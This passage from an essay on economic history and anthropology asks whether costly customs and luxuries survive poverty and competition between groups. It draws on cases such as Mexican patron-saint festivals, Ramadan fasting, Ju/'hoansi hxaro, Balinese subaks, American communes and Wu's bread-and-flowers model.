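But the people getting poorer did not decide whether to build cathedrals. If the population quadruples and income per head halves, as in the earlier example, the total harvest doubles. The Church claimed a tithe, in principle a tenth of everything the land produced, so its tithes would double too. Landlords who took a fixed share of the crop would gain in the same way, and many gave land or money to churches. A bishop could start a larger cathedral because there were more peasants, even though each had less to spare.

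The cathedrals are therefore good evidence that bishops, monks and lords valued religious building and kept doing it under pressure from rivals, but weak evidence of what a ploughman would have done with his tithe if he had been free to keep it. He may well have been proud of the cathedral and believed it helped his soul, but he had to pay the tithe whether or not he did.

Parish churches are better evidence about ordinary people. In late medieval England, custom usually made the rector responsible for the chancel, where the altar stood, and the parishioners responsible for the nave, where they stood during services. Parishioners raised part of the money through bequests and "church ales", parties where they sold each other beer they had brewed. It was hard to refuse to contribute in a small village, and the richer families often gave most. Still, villagers had some say in how much to spend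 on the church, while they had none over the tithe.

### The statues of Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, is the standard example of a people who ruined themselves by building monuments. Polynesians settled this small, very remote island in about the twelfth or thirteenth century, carved nearly a thousand stone statues and set many of them on platforms along the coast. In the account that Jared Diamond made famous in *Collapse* (2005), rival clans built ever larger statues and cut down the island's palms, partly to move the statues. In this account, the soil washed away without the trees, and hunger, war and a steep fall in population followed, all before the first Europeans arrived in 1722.

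If that were true, Rapa Nui would be a striking case of a population putting more into ceremony than it could sustain. Recent evidence is against it. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. When a population crashes, the survivors' descendants have more recent common ancestors, so they share longer stretches of identical DNA. The team used these patterns to reconstruct the island's past population size. They found no sign of a crash in the 1600s, and the population seems to have grown until the nineteenth century.

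Archaeologists have reached the same conclusion in other ways. Robert DiNapoli and colleagues analysed radiocarbon dates from the statue platforms in 2020 and concluded that islanders were still building and using them after 1722, by which time, in Diamond's account, the society was already in ruins. In 2024, Dylan Davis and colleagues used satellite images to map the gardens where islanders grew sweet potatoes among broken rocks. The gardens covered far less land than earlier researchers had thought, enough to help feed a few thousand people, roughly the number that early European visitors estimated. So there was probably never a much larger population to collapse. The worst documented disaster came in the 1860s, when slave raiders from Peru carried off a large part of the population and the few who returned brought smallpox.

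The statues may still have taken a lot of labor and resources. The palms disappeared, though rats that ate the nuts may have done much of the damage. A famine that killed one person in twenty would also not show up in fifteen genomes. But the islanders carved and moved statues for several centuries on a small, dry and not very fertile island, apparently without a collapse.

Rapa Nui is a better test of whether poverty erodes values than of whether competition does. No neighbouring people could sail in and replace the statue builders with harder-working farmers, so a habit that took so much labour could last there when it might not have lasted on a mainland. Clans on the island did compete with each other, and a clan that carved less could have raised more children and taken over its neighbours' land, but nobody knows whether any clan tried. Archaeologists also disagree about whether powerful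 chiefs ordered the work or groups of relatives did it for themselves, so it is hard to say whose values the statues represent.

### Who paid for the saint's day

Mexico's village festivals left a fuller record of who paid for them. Most Mexican towns hold a yearly festival for a patron saint, a custom the Spanish introduced after the conquest. *Religious Festivals and Economic Development* (Montero and Yang, 2022) brings together much of the historical and anthropological writing on these festivals. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, local governments in the Valley of Mexico spent three-quarters of their annual revenue on festivals. They usually lasted at least three days and included processions, sermons, music, dancing, fireworks, bull runs and feasting.

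By the 1790s the colonial government thought this excessive and limited what towns could spend. Villagers kept up their celebrations instead of keeping the money, and passed the cost to individual households, which took turns as *mayordomo*, or sponsor. In a typical village, 10 to 15 per cent of households served each year. This episode is better evidence of what ordinary people valued than a cathedral is, because the villagers found a way around a limit imposed from above.

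Sponsors paid heavily. In 1973, the 28 *mayordomos* of Santiago Yaitepec, a village in Oaxaca, spent an average of 4,566 pesos each, or about $2,200 in 2020 money. They divided it as follows:

| What the sponsors paid for | Share of spending |
|---|---|
| Food other than meat | 38% |
| Meat | 14% |
| Mescal, a strong spirit | 20% |
| A fund for a new church | 23% |
| Fireworks, incense, cigarettes and similar goods | 5% |

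The food alone would have fed the whole village for 13.5 days, or nearly 4 per cent of the year. But the villagers ate that food, so for them it was more a transfer from that year's sponsors to everyone else than a loss. The rest of the total, a little under half, went on drink, fireworks and the church fund. A sponsor's family could still suffer badly. Custom kept the expenses nearly the same every year, so they were much harder to meet after a bad harvest, and some villagers had to sell land.

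Many households volunteered, because sponsoring a festival was the surest way to gain prestige. Others served only under strong social pressure, and sometimes physical force. One anthropologist heard appointed men say that the office robbed them of time and money, but that the people had chosen them and they would do their best. A village feast therefore shows what villagers expected of each other, rather than what each family would have chosen alone. Those expectations still reflect ordinary people's values much more closely than a tax or a tithe does.

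### When the festival falls at harvest

Montero and Yang used differences in timing to study whether festivals make people poorer in the long run. Nearly every town has a festival, but the saint's day falls at a busy time for farmers in some towns and at a slack time in others. A list of expenses would not show the long-run effect. Neither would comparing towns that celebrate a lot with towns that celebrate little, since rich towns can afford bigger festivals and poor towns may be more devout.

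For each town in the heartland of New Spain, they took the saint's official date from the Church's calendar. They took the best dates for planting and harvesting maize from a United Nations database that estimates them from climate and geography. They did not use the dates when townspeople actually celebrated or planted, because a well-run town might have moved those to avoid a clash. A festival counted as clashing if it fell in the 30 days before the best planting date or the 30 days after the best harvest date. About 12 per cent of the 1,593 towns had such a festival.

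The method works only if festivals clash with planting or harvest by accident, and the history suggests that they usually did. The Spanish often chose a saint who resembled a local god, or whose feast fell on the day they first arrived, and in some places people are said to have drawn the saint's name from a bowl. In the data, festivals are no rarer at planting and harvest than at other times, which suggests that towns did not avoid those months. Towns with clashing festivals also have similar land, rainfall and altitude to other towns.

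In 2010, household income was roughly 20 per cent lower in towns whose festivals clashed with planting or harvest, with a margin of error from about 5 to 30 per cent. These towns also got less from their maize fields, and more of their workers were still in farming. Festivals one or two months away from the busy season had no clear effect. This is what one would expect if festivals take time and money when the fields need both. A farmer who pays for fireworks in the planting month may have too little left for seed and fertiliser, and one who feasts right after the harvest may spend what he should have saved.

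Montero and Yang point out that a gap of 20 per cent could build up without anyone noticing it from one year to the next. If a town's economy grew by just 0.1 percentage points less each year, the gap would reach about that size over 200 years. Incomes in these towns were also more equal. People there were more religious, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and belonged to more community groups, by about a fifth, though both differences are of borderline statistical significance. Devotion may make people less willing to move the festival to another date, and poverty may have made them more devout.

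Every town in the comparison holds a festival, so the figure of 20 per cent measures only the cost of holding it at a bad time. Montero and Yang say that a well-timed festival might even help a town's economy, and they do not claim that people in the poorer towns are worse off overall.

The population figures are more direct evidence on erosion, because Mexico was probably Malthusian before the twentieth century, meaning that lower farm output led to a smaller population. In 1570 and 1650 the two groups of towns had about the same population density. By 1900 the towns with clashing festivals had fewer people on the same land, and the estimates imply that without the clash they would now have about 21 per cent more people. This is a disadvantage of about 1.3 per cent per generation from 1650 to 2010, and it arises partly because people can move away.

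So a badly timed feast seems to have put towns at a disadvantage nearly as large as the one assumed in the earlier arithmetic about the rats. At that rate, towns without the handicap would need about 350 generations, or some 8,700 years, to go from 1 per cent of the population to half. The Spanish brought these festivals less than 500 years ago, so selection between towns would have been far too slow to remove even the clash of dates, let alone the festivals. Towns could have moved the feast much faster by copying their more prosperous neighbours, but 84 per cent of them still celebrate on the official day.

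### A longer fast

Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott (2015), in *Does Religion Affect Economic Growth and Happiness*, studied another religious duty whose difficulty depends on the calendar. During Ramadan, Muslims abstain from food and drink between dawn and sunset. The Islamic year is 10 or 11 days shorter than the solar year, so Ramadan moves through all the seasons in about 33 years. Because Turkey is further from the equator than Bangladesh, its daily fast is longer than Bangladesh's when Ramadan falls in the northern summer and shorter when it falls in winter.

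They compared economic growth and fasting hours in 29 countries where at least three-quarters of the people were Muslim, between 1950 and 2011:

growth = −0.127 × log(fasting hours) + country effect + year effect

The country effect removes anything permanent about a place, such as its climate or institutions. The year effect removes anything that happened everywhere at once, including the season in which Ramadan fell. After both adjustments, countries still grew more slowly in years when their fast was unusually long compared with those of other countries. A fast 10 per cent longer, or a bit over an hour a day, reduced growth in output per worker by about 1.2 percentage points that year. The length of the fast made no difference in countries with few Muslims, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

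This effect is surprisingly large. Ramadan is about a twelfth of the year, so if the whole loss fell within the month, one extra hour of fasting would have to cut that month's output by about 14 per cent. Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott think some of the loss comes later, as people put less weight on work and supply less labour. The loss doesn't accumulate, because a country that has long fasts when Ramadan falls in summer has short ones when it falls in winter, and catches up.

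People nevertheless reported being happier. In surveys of about 70,000 Muslims, a 10 per cent longer fast raised the share who called themselves happy by 4 or 5 percentage points, and the share who rated their satisfaction with life above 5 out of 10 by 12 to 14 points. Very few answered during Ramadan, so the pleasure of the evening meals does not fully explain the result. Such a big change from an extra hour of fasting a day is hard to believe, and the direction of the result deserves more confidence than its size. But on this evidence, people gave up some income for a religious duty and did not feel worse off.

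Longer fasts had mixed social effects. Fewer people were active in religious organisations afterwards, and more were active in other kinds. Mosque attendance did not change on average, but people whose background suggested weak commitment went less often, and attendance among the most committed rose relative to theirs. A 10 per cent longer fast reduced by about 4 percentage points the share of people who said that most people can be trusted. In Mexico the costlier festivals went with more religious participation, but the fasting results show that an expensive ritual does not always draw a whole community closer together.

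As in Mexico, the comparison is between more and less costly versions of a custom that everyone keeps. Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott warn that their figures cannot show what would happen without Ramadan. Modern Muslim countries are also above subsistence income, so a percentage point of growth is not a matter of survival for most of their people. But they cite other researchers' findings that when women fast early in pregnancy, their babies weigh less at birth and are more likely to have disabilities later in life, which is a harm that selection could act on. Islamic law excuses several groups from the fast, including travellers, the sick and women who are breastfeeding, so some of the people whom fasting would endanger most can keep the custom without taking on its full risk.

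## What costly culture did for the people who kept it

A family that eats less before a wedding may gain in-laws who will help in a bad year. If people gain more from customs like this than they give up, families that drop the customs will fall behind, and the sect of rats that gave up art would have died out instead of taking over the island. Checking this means measuring both what people gave up for a custom and what they got back, which few researchers have managed to do.

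### Gifts as insurance

The Ju/'hoansi used to exchange gifts in a system called hxaro. Someone gave a partner a string of beads, an arrow or a piece of clothing, and the partner gave something back months or years later. The two gifts did not have to match in value. As long as gifts kept coming, each partner knew the relationship was sound and that they could live on the other's land if food ran short at home.

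Wiessner, who recorded the firelight conversations, also measured hxaro in 1974 at /Kae/kae, then a very remote settlement in Botswana. She asked adults about their partners, and had 51 people show her everything they owned and tell her where each item came from. Wiessner and Huang (2022) report the results in *A 44-y perspective on the influence of cash on Ju/'hoansi Bushman networks*. The average person had 15 partners, living 2 to 200 kilometres away, and spent 4.4 months a year staying with them. People owned only about 21 things each, and had received 69 per cent of them as hxaro gifts.

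Wiessner compares these ties to insurance, according to Peaceful Societies. An invented example shows why distance matters. Suppose wild food fails in any one area one year in ten. A family with nowhere else to go will be hungry in those years. If it has partners in three other areas, and each area fails independently, all four will fail together only once in 10,000 years. But if half of the bad years come from droughts that cover the whole region, partners can only reduce the risk to about one year in twenty. Partners in the next camp would be easier to visit, but they would usually be hungry at the same time.

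Hxaro was less of a burden than it appears from the figures. Visitors hunted and gathered for themselves, so they kept working during their months away from home. Beads passed along long chains of partners and remained in use. The main burdens were the labour of making gifts, the walking, and the food that visitors took from their hosts' land. People also kept up some partnerships that brought them nothing, which one man explained by saying that "useless people often have good children".

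The best evidence that hxaro worked as insurance comes from its decline. Wiessner repeated her inventory in 2017 and 2018 with 150 people across the border in Namibia, who by then lived in settled villages and had wages, pensions and government food. Few knew of hxaro except from stories. The share of gifts that came from distant relatives or people who were not kin had fallen from 23 per cent in 1974 to 1 per cent by 2018. Settled villages soon use up the wild food around them, so a visitor who stays for months can no longer contribute much. Money also made giving more expensive. A hunter loses little by sharing meat that would spoil before he could eat it, but someone who gives away cash loses the full amount.

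Women still bought beads to wear themselves, so the taste for beads lasted longer than the custom of giving them to distant partners in hxaro. One would expect this if people had kept hxaro because it was useful as well as enjoyable. But other things had changed too, including a border fence that made visits harder, and the two inventories come from different villages. Wiessner and Huang also did not test whether people with more partners lost fewer children in bad years, which is the benefit that would matter most for natural selection.

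Sharing may have explanations other than kindness. Winterhalder's *Gifts Given, Gifts Taken* (1997) reviews several models of sharing, including showing off and "tolerated theft", in which people let others take food because defending it is not worth the trouble. In an experiment described in Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*, Hadza players dividing tokens for food rarely shared equally when they could keep more, and many took everything. If much daily sharing is a response to demands, it is weaker evidence that kindness survives hardship. Tolerated theft explains meat-sharing in camp better than it explains hxaro, though, since a partner 200 kilometres away cannot make demands every day.

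### Rice, pests and the Goddess of the Lakes

Rice farmers in Bali hold ceremonies at a network of water temples and regard irrigation water as a gift from the Goddess of the Lakes. They also belong to local groups called *subaks*, which have agreed on planting and irrigation dates since the eleventh century. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing argued that these religious institutions helped farmers solve a problem of timing. If everyone plants at once, they all need water at once, and the farmers downstream may not get enough, but if they plant at different times, rats and insects can always move to another ripe field.

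Lansing, Thurner and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces*, describe the problem as a game between two farmers. A full harvest is worth 1. If both plant on the same date, the upstream farmer takes the water he needs and the downstream farmer loses a share δ of his crop. If they plant on different dates, pests destroy a share ρ of both crops. Total harvests are larger with a single date when ρ is more than half of δ. With made-up losses of 0.4 from drought and 0.3 from pests, the harvests are:

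| | Upstream farmer | Downstream farmer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different dates | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Same date, upstream farmer takes water first | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Same date, farmers share the shortage equally | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The downstream farmer would rather plant on a different date from his upstream neighbour than plant at the same time and run short of water. But planting together keeps pests down, so the upstream farmer has a selfish reason to let more water through so that his neighbour will plant when he does. When Lansing's team asked 150 farmers whether pests or water shortages were worse, those upstream were more worried about pests and the others about water, as the game predicts.

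The team then simulated 10,000 farms, each copying the planting dates of the neighbour with the best harvest. After about ten plantings, the farms had formed patches with shared dates, and harvests were close to the maximum. Satellite images of six rice-growing regions showed patches with a similar range of sizes. The match is suggestive but not decisive, because it depends on how the team set the balance between pests and drought, and many other processes produce the same pattern of sizes.

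A government programme in the 1970s provided a better test. Officials told Balinese farmers to plant new varieties of rice as often as possible, and took away the *subaks*' right to set planting dates. Harvests rose at first, but within two years irrigation workers reported chaos over water and "explosions of pest populations". Yields recovered only when farmers went back to planting together. Few other customs in the record have been tested this directly, with people stopping a practice, suffering for it and resuming it.

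But the trial tested shared planting dates, not offerings to a goddess. Lansing and colleagues say their model works without temples or a ritual calendar. The temples gave leaders of several *subaks* a place to negotiate, and the calendar helped them plan, so both probably made agreement easier. Farmers may also have trusted an agreement more when they had made it in a sacred place. The ceremonies seem to have been a poor timetable for farming. A teaching case from SESYNC, an American environmental research centre, notes that different *subaks* had different sequences of ritual, which did not always match the work in the fields. A secular committee might have done as well with fewer resources, but we can't know that from a study of harvests alone.

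### Costly rules in communes

Religious groups often demand things that have no obvious use, such as fasting, plain clothes or giving up alcohol. Costly-signalling theory explains these demands as a way to find out who is serious. In an invented example, membership of a commune is worth 10 a year, and joining requires sacrifices worth 50. Someone who means to stay ten years gets 100, a net gain of 50. Someone who wants free meals for two years would get only 20, less than the sacrifices, so he stays away. This works only if the sacrifices are worth less than membership is to a loyal member and more than it is to a freeloader. An easy promise would not separate the two, since both could make it.

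The anthropologist William Irons described religious ritual as a "hard-to-fake" sign of commitment, and Richard Sosis developed the idea in *Why aren't we all hutterites?* (2003). Ritual is supposed to help members trust one another, so that they work harder for the group and cheat less. A fast can therefore be useful to the group even if fasting has no benefit in itself.

In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Sosis and Bressler tested the theory on 83 communes from the nineteenth-century United States. Members shared their work and often their property, so a commune full of idlers would soon collapse. Sosis and Bressler counted the restrictions and rituals that each commune imposed, such as bans on meat, tobacco, jewellery or contact with outsiders. Religious communes imposed more than twice as many as secular ones. Among the religious communes, those with more restrictions and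 rituals lasted longer, even after adjustment for size, income and founding date. The number made no clear difference to how long secular communes lasted.

The result for secular communes is a problem for the simplest version of the theory, because a ban on coffee should put off freeloaders whether or not members think God ordered it. Patheos' *Why religious communes succeed and secular ones fail* (2009), a blog post about the study, suggests that a believer may expect a god to repay the sacrifice, while a secular member must find the reward in the commune itself. If that is right, costly rules work only on people who already believe in them. Alternatively, devout people may put up with more rules and would have stayed together anyway. Long-lived communes also had more time to add rules and to leave records of them.

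Religious communes also lasted longer than secular ones in other data, at least before adjustment for other differences between them. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, cite an earlier study of 143 American communes, in which 63 per cent of religious ones survived for ten years but only 17 per cent of secular ones. In their own sample of 454 modern communes, 86 per cent of the religious ones listed in 1995 still existed in 2000, compared with 78 per cent of the others. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for size, age, land ownership and several other features. Neither joining fees nor income sharing had a clear effect on survival.

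Bader and colleagues' figures do not justify their conclusion that earlier researchers almost invariably got the wrong answer. The odds of survival were about 1.8 times as high for religious communes before adjustment and still about 1.5 times as high after it. Missing data had by then cut the sample to 233, which made any effect harder to detect. Adjusting for age could also hide part of religion's effect, since religious communes may have been older because religion had helped them last. And the directories they used left out monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the strictest and most durable communities in North America.

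The modern data do cast doubt on the size of the advantage. The gap was far larger in the nineteenth century, perhaps because life outside a commune was harder then and members lost more when one collapsed. The earlier gap may also look larger because historians have better records of the religious communes that lasted.

The commune studies measure only how well communes survived, and a demanding rule can help a commune last while ending its members' family lines. The Shakers, one of the longest-lasting communal sects in the United States, required celibacy and depended on converts and adopted children. Their rules kept the group going for generations but ensured that committed members left no descendants.

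Some evidence suggests that individuals benefit too. The anthropologist Eleanor Power studied religious acts in villages in southern India, where some people walk across hot coals to honour a goddess. According to PsyPost's *Religious actions convey pro-social intent, finds study* (2016), she found that such acts signal a willingness to contribute to the community. People with that reputation may find it easier to get help, which would offset at least some of the burden.

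### Storytellers among the Agta

In *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, Daniel Smith and his colleagues studied whether storytelling among the Agta benefited both the group and the individual. They asked 297 people in 18 camps to name the best storytellers they lived with. Agta stories often have a moral about getting along. In one, the sun and the moon fight over who should light the sky, find that they are equally strong, and agree to take turns. Of 89 stories the researchers collected from seven forager societies, about 70 per cent concerned social behaviour.

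The researchers measured cooperation by giving 290 adults up to ten tokens each, one for every camp-mate in the game. Each token was worth 125 grams of rice, about a meal. Players decided in private whether to keep each token or give it to someone. On average they kept 63 per cent. Players gave more away in camps where people named more of their neighbours as good storytellers. When the average person's share of nominations was one percentage point higher, giving was 2.2 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from about 0.5 to 3.8.

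The researchers also measured popularity by asking people to name up to five others they would most like to live with. Skilled storytellers had nearly twice the odds of being chosen, after adjustment for kinship, distance and other skills. A reputation as a good fisher raised the odds by only half. People seemed to prefer living with a good storyteller to living with a good fisher, which is striking in a society that shares food widely.

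Skilled storytellers also had 0.53 more living children than other adults of the same age and sex in the same camp (margin of error 0.10 to 0.96). Even if the others averaged six living children, which is surely too high, this would be an advantage of about 9 per cent. The artless rats in the earlier example needed an advantage of 1 per cent to take over. The researchers suggest that camp-mates reward storytellers with food and other help, and storytellers did receive more rice in the game.

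All of these results are correlations. A friendly camp might both praise its storytellers and share its rice, without either causing the other. The researchers partly checked for this by looking at how often people in 11 of the camps met, and the result held, but 18 camps is a small sample for finding a trend. Having more children may also make someone a better storyteller, since a parent of five has a bigger audience every night than a parent of two and so gets more practice. Confidence, good health or a large family could also make someone both a better storyteller and a more successful parent. The size of the advantage is another reason for doubt. If children inherited the skill and it brought 9 per cent more descendants, it could spread from 1 per cent of a population to half in about 53 generations, and good storytellers would hardly stand out by now.

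The study also gives little support to the idea that storytelling works like a peacock's tail, as a display to attract mates. Among peafowl the males display, but Agta women were at least as likely as men to be known as good storytellers. Smith and his colleagues did not examine whether storytellers attracted more partners, and their results fit better with storytellers benefiting from neighbours' help than from success in courtship.

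### The potlatch

A custom can benefit the person who keeps it and still make everyone poorer. The usual example is the potlatch of the Kwakwaka'wakw people of coastal British Columbia, whom anthropologists called the Kwakiutl. A chief or another person of rank invited guests to witness a claim to a title, a marriage or an inheritance. The host fed them, often for days, and gave them blankets, canoes and other goods. A guest of similar rank then had to hold a potlatch at least as generous or lose standing.

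Most of this wealth changed hands and remained in use, but in the fiercest contests, hosts also destroyed property to shame their rivals. They poured fish oil onto the fire and broke up coppers, decorated metal sheets that could be worth thousands of blankets. This destruction makes sense as a signal of wealth, because only a very rich man could afford it, but not as insurance against a bad year, because burnt oil can't feed anyone.

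Suppose two rival chiefs each own goods worth 100 blankets, and each destroys 40 blankets' worth. They are still equals, but together they have lost 80. If one had refused, he would have kept his 40 and lost his rank. Alexander's general rule describes this well, since both chiefs make the sacrifice and neither ends up ahead. But unlike the rats on the island, who give up art to get food, the chiefs give up food and blankets to win at ceremony, so their competition preserved the ceremony and wasted their wealth.

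The potlatch is weaker evidence about people near the limit. Helen Codere's *Fighting with Property* (1950) showed that potlatches grew enormously in the nineteenth century. By then the Kwakiutl could get factory-made blankets through trade and wages, and imported diseases had killed so many people that there were more titles than obvious heirs. They had far more goods per head than their ancestors. Stuart Piddocke argued in 1965 that the older, smaller potlatches had moved food from groups with a good salmon run to groups with a bad one, which would make them more like hxaro. There are few direct records of those early feasts, so his argument relies a good deal on reconstruction.

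### Pleasures that may have no function

Some scholars doubt that art and stories ever had a function of their own. In an essay for ProSocial World (2017), Smith recalls the psychologist Steven Pinker's phrase "evolutionary cheesecake". People evolved a taste for fat and sugar when both were scarce, and cheesecake, a recent invention, satisfies that taste unusually well. Similarly, stories may be a by-product of an interest in other people's affairs that evolved because gossip was useful.

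Smith and his colleagues reply that storytelling takes time, energy and practice, so people who skipped it should have had more children unless it brought some benefit. This argument is weak for firelight stories, which took almost no time or energy from other work. The by-product explanation is less convincing for the thousands of hours of carving at Sunghir. Either the beads brought some benefit, or selection was too weak to act on the lost time.

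By-products can also last because they are hard to remove on their own. If people enjoy stories because of the same abilities they use to understand their neighbours, a child born indifferent to stories might also be bad at judging whom to trust. Selection for those abilities would then preserve the enjoyment too, even if stories themselves were not useful. On this account, good storytellers need not do any better than other people, which is roughly the opposite of what Smith's team found.

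Researchers can easily invent a function for a custom after the fact, and they may also choose to study customs that look useful. The studies of hxaro and Balinese rice are more persuasive than most because they include a time when people stopped practicing the custom, so readers can compare the periods before and after. For the Agta, Smith and his colleagues suggest following camps as storytellers join or leave, or checking whether people share more after hearing a story about sharing.

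### What usefulness protects

If the survival benefits of hxaro outweighed the time and goods it took, a family that cared only about survival would have kept it too. In that case, its long history shows that some of the things people valued were also useful, but not that competition spares values that make survival harder. This refutes the version of erosion in which people living at subsistence do nothing but get food. It does not rule out the future Bostrom fears, in which such things stop being useful.

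Usefulness protects a custom less when something less demanding can do the same job. In principle, the Balinese could have kept their planting dates without the offerings, and Namibian pensions did replace part of what distant partners had provided. Signals of commitment are harder to replace with something easier, because the demands they make on people are what make them convincing. But almost any demanding practice can serve as a signal. A group can test its members with song and dance, or with celibacy and hunger, and competition between groups favors the more pleasant test only if it also works better.

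A custom that people kept despite knowing it was a net loss would be stronger evidence that costly values can survive competition. The closest examples are the Mexican festivals that fall at planting or harvest. Most of the towns still hold the feast on the saint's official day, which lowers their income, even though they could probably have kept most of the prestige, company and devotion if they had moved it a month or two away from the busy season.

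## How competition between groups can select against luxuries

The Mexican towns with badly timed festivals had neighbours who outgrew them but did not conquer them. Where groups fight over land, a group with fewer people may not survive. If another people takes over its land, a custom may disappear even though everyone who practised it wanted to keep it.

### Bread and flowers

The earlier population model had only one good, so it could not represent the difference between a people that only grows food and one that also carves masks. The economist Lemin Wu's *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* (2015) divides consumption into bread, which feeds people, and flowers, which they enjoy but which hardly affect how many of their children survive.

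In a simple version of this idea, a group spends a share s of its labour on luxuries, and the rest of its labour produces food. With the same diminishing returns as before, food per head is

x = A·(1−s)^(1−α)·N^(−α)

Only food affects births and deaths. They balance at some level of food per head, x*, so the population settles at

N* = (A/x*)^(1/α)·(1−s)^((1−α)/α)

The first factor is the population the group would have without luxuries, and the second is the fraction of it that remains with them. If α = 0.5, the second factor is just 1 − s, so a group that spends a fifth of its labour on luxuries has 20 per cent fewer people. With A = 10 and x* = 1, as in the earlier example, the two groups look like this:

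| | No luxuries | A fifth of labour on luxuries |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 80 |
| People's worth of labour on food | 100 | 64 |
| Food produced | 100 | 80 |
| Food per head | 1 | 1 |
| People's worth of labour on luxuries | 0 | 16 |

The smaller group eats as well as the larger one and has carvings and music too. Wu calls luxury "socially free" for this reason. The people who lose out are those who died, or were never born, because of it while the population was settling at its lower level.

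Suppose the smaller group now gives up its luxuries. At first each of its 80 members has about 12 per cent more food. The population then grows to 100 and food per head falls back to 1, so the group ends up with 20 more people and no music.

The deficit depends on how much an extra worker adds to the harvest. If land is so scarce that extra workers add little (α = 0.7), the same luxuries reduce the population by only 9 per cent. If extra workers add a lot (α = 0.3), they reduce it by 41 per cent. For the same α, luxuries that use up food reduce the population even more. With α = 0.5, a group that burned a fifth of its harvest as an offering would have 64 people instead of 100.

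### From fewer people to lost customs

Two groups could coexist indefinitely if neither could take the other's land. *Natural Selection and Neanderthal Extinction in a Malthusian Economy* (Chu 2022) models competition between hunter-gatherer groups when the larger group can occupy more land. Whether the smaller group dies out depends on how strongly a group's share of the land responds to its share of the population.

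The group of 80 shows why. Let e be the percentage by which a group's land grows, relative to its rival's, when its relative numbers grow by 1 per cent. If the groups start with equal land and then follow this rule, the ratio of the smaller population to the larger settles at 0.8^(1/(1−e)). That is 80 per cent at e = 0, where borders never move, 64 per cent at e = 0.5 and 11 per cent at e = 0.9. If e is 1 or more, the smaller group keeps losing land until it disappears. Mountains, walls and open sea keep e low, and so does having little contact with other groups, as on Rapa Nui.

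Levine and Modica (2013), however, argue in *Anti-Malthus* that conflict favours the society with the most free resources, which is not always the one with the most people. Free resources are what remains after a society has fed its people, given them a reason to work and met other claims, such as those of its elites. In their example, 100 people produce 100 units of food and eat all of it, leaving nothing for an army. On the same land, 25 people would produce 50 units and eat 25, leaving the largest surplus any population there could have. On this view, the likely winner is a society that limits its births and spends the surplus on power.

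This puts the rats who gave up art to find more food at a disadvantage. The group of 80 could turn its carvers into 16 full-time soldiers without anyone going hungry, while its larger rival would have to take workers off the land. Labour spent on luxuries can therefore serve as a military reserve, if people are willing to give up the luxuries in time. But a rival with the same spare labour and no carvings could keep 16 soldiers permanently. Competition would then erode art without making everyone poor, because the surplus would go to the army.

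Migration can also erode luxuries, and Wu's theory depends mostly on this. Suppose one village in a region discovers a better way to grow flowers. Life there becomes more pleasant, so people move in from the surrounding villages until crowding makes it no better than anywhere else. The villagers then have more flowers than their neighbours but less bread, so deaths exceed births, and the village needs a steady flow of newcomers to maintain its population. If the newcomers keep the skills and tastes of their old homes, they gradually dilute the culture that made the village attractive.

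If the newcomers instead adopt the flower village's habits after moving there, more and more people live that way, even though the village's families do not replace themselves. Ordinary imitation should help luxuries too. A farmer who sees that another village eats as well as his own and has better music has good reason to copy the music, but he would copy the austere village only if he admired the size of its army.

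In the fourth century BC the minister Shang Yang reorganised the Chinese kingdom of Qin, one of seven competing states. According to Wu, he punished commerce, rewarded farming, forbade people to move and restricted entertainment. Qin later conquered its six rivals. Here competition eroded pleasures through a decision by the state's leaders, as in Dafoe's examples. But the dynasty collapsed about 15 years after its victory, so the case is better evidence that austerity can win wars than that an austere society can last.

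Some luxuries survive competition between groups because they also help in war. A group that sings and feasts together may fight together better, and if this makes up for having a fifth fewer people, competition will spread these customs instead of removing them. Wu gives the example of literacy, suggesting that Europeans learned to read so they could read the Bible, and then found that readers made better engineers and more enthusiastic nationalists.

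### The family that skips the feast

Selection within a group works differently. Suppose that each family in the group of 80 farms its own plot and gives a fifth of its labour to festivals. A family that skips the festivals and farms instead gets about 12 per cent more food from its plot. At the birth and death rates in the earlier example, it would grow by 0.24 per cent a year while the other families stayed the same size. If its descendants also skipped the festivals, such families would go from 1 per cent of the village to half in about 1,950 years.

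To prevent this, the neighbours need only reduce the family's food by about 11 per cent, which they could do by refusing to help with its harvest. They could also refuse to let their children marry into the family. Such punishment can keep almost any custom going within a village, even one that uses a lot of resources. But the village still has a smaller population, and remains vulnerable to a rival village where nobody holds the festival.

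Selection within groups favors luxuries that bring status, while selection between groups works against them. Wu compares these luxuries to a peacock's tail. A young man who gives fewer flowers has more bread but may not find a wife, so each family does better by spending on flowers. But one man's success in finding a wife is another's loss, so the spending doesn't raise the group's total number of children, and the group is smaller than it could be.

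Groups usually die out less often than families do, which makes selection between them slow. But Wu cites a 1995 study by Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who used records of warfare in New Guinea and found that 5 of 14 Mae Enga groups disappeared in 50 years, about 18 per cent per generation. (Wu calls the Mae Enga hunter-gatherers, but they live by growing sweet potatoes and raising pigs.) Even so, Soltis and his colleagues thought that a custom would usually need 500 to 1,000 years to spread through selection between groups. Survivors of a defeated group also often joined other groups and could take their customs with them. Wu concludes that a group that spent too much on luxuries would hardly survive in such conditions, but we cannot tell from the count of extinctions whether the groups that disappeared had spent more on ceremony than the others.

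### Why living standards stayed flat

Wu uses the two-good model to challenge the usual explanation for thousands of years of poverty. If A is a society's skill at producing bread, B its skill at producing flowers, and β a number between 0 and 1 for how much people value flowers, then well-being in his model settles at

U = x*·(B/A)^β·(β/(1−β))^β

Population growth fixes bread per head at x*, but it doesn't stop skill with flowers (B) from rising faster than skill with bread (A). In the long run, well-being grows at β times the difference between the two growth rates. If β = 0.5, and skill with bread improves by 0.5 per cent a decade and skill with flowers by 1 per cent, people become about 12 times better off in 10,000 years, even though Malthus's limit on food still holds.

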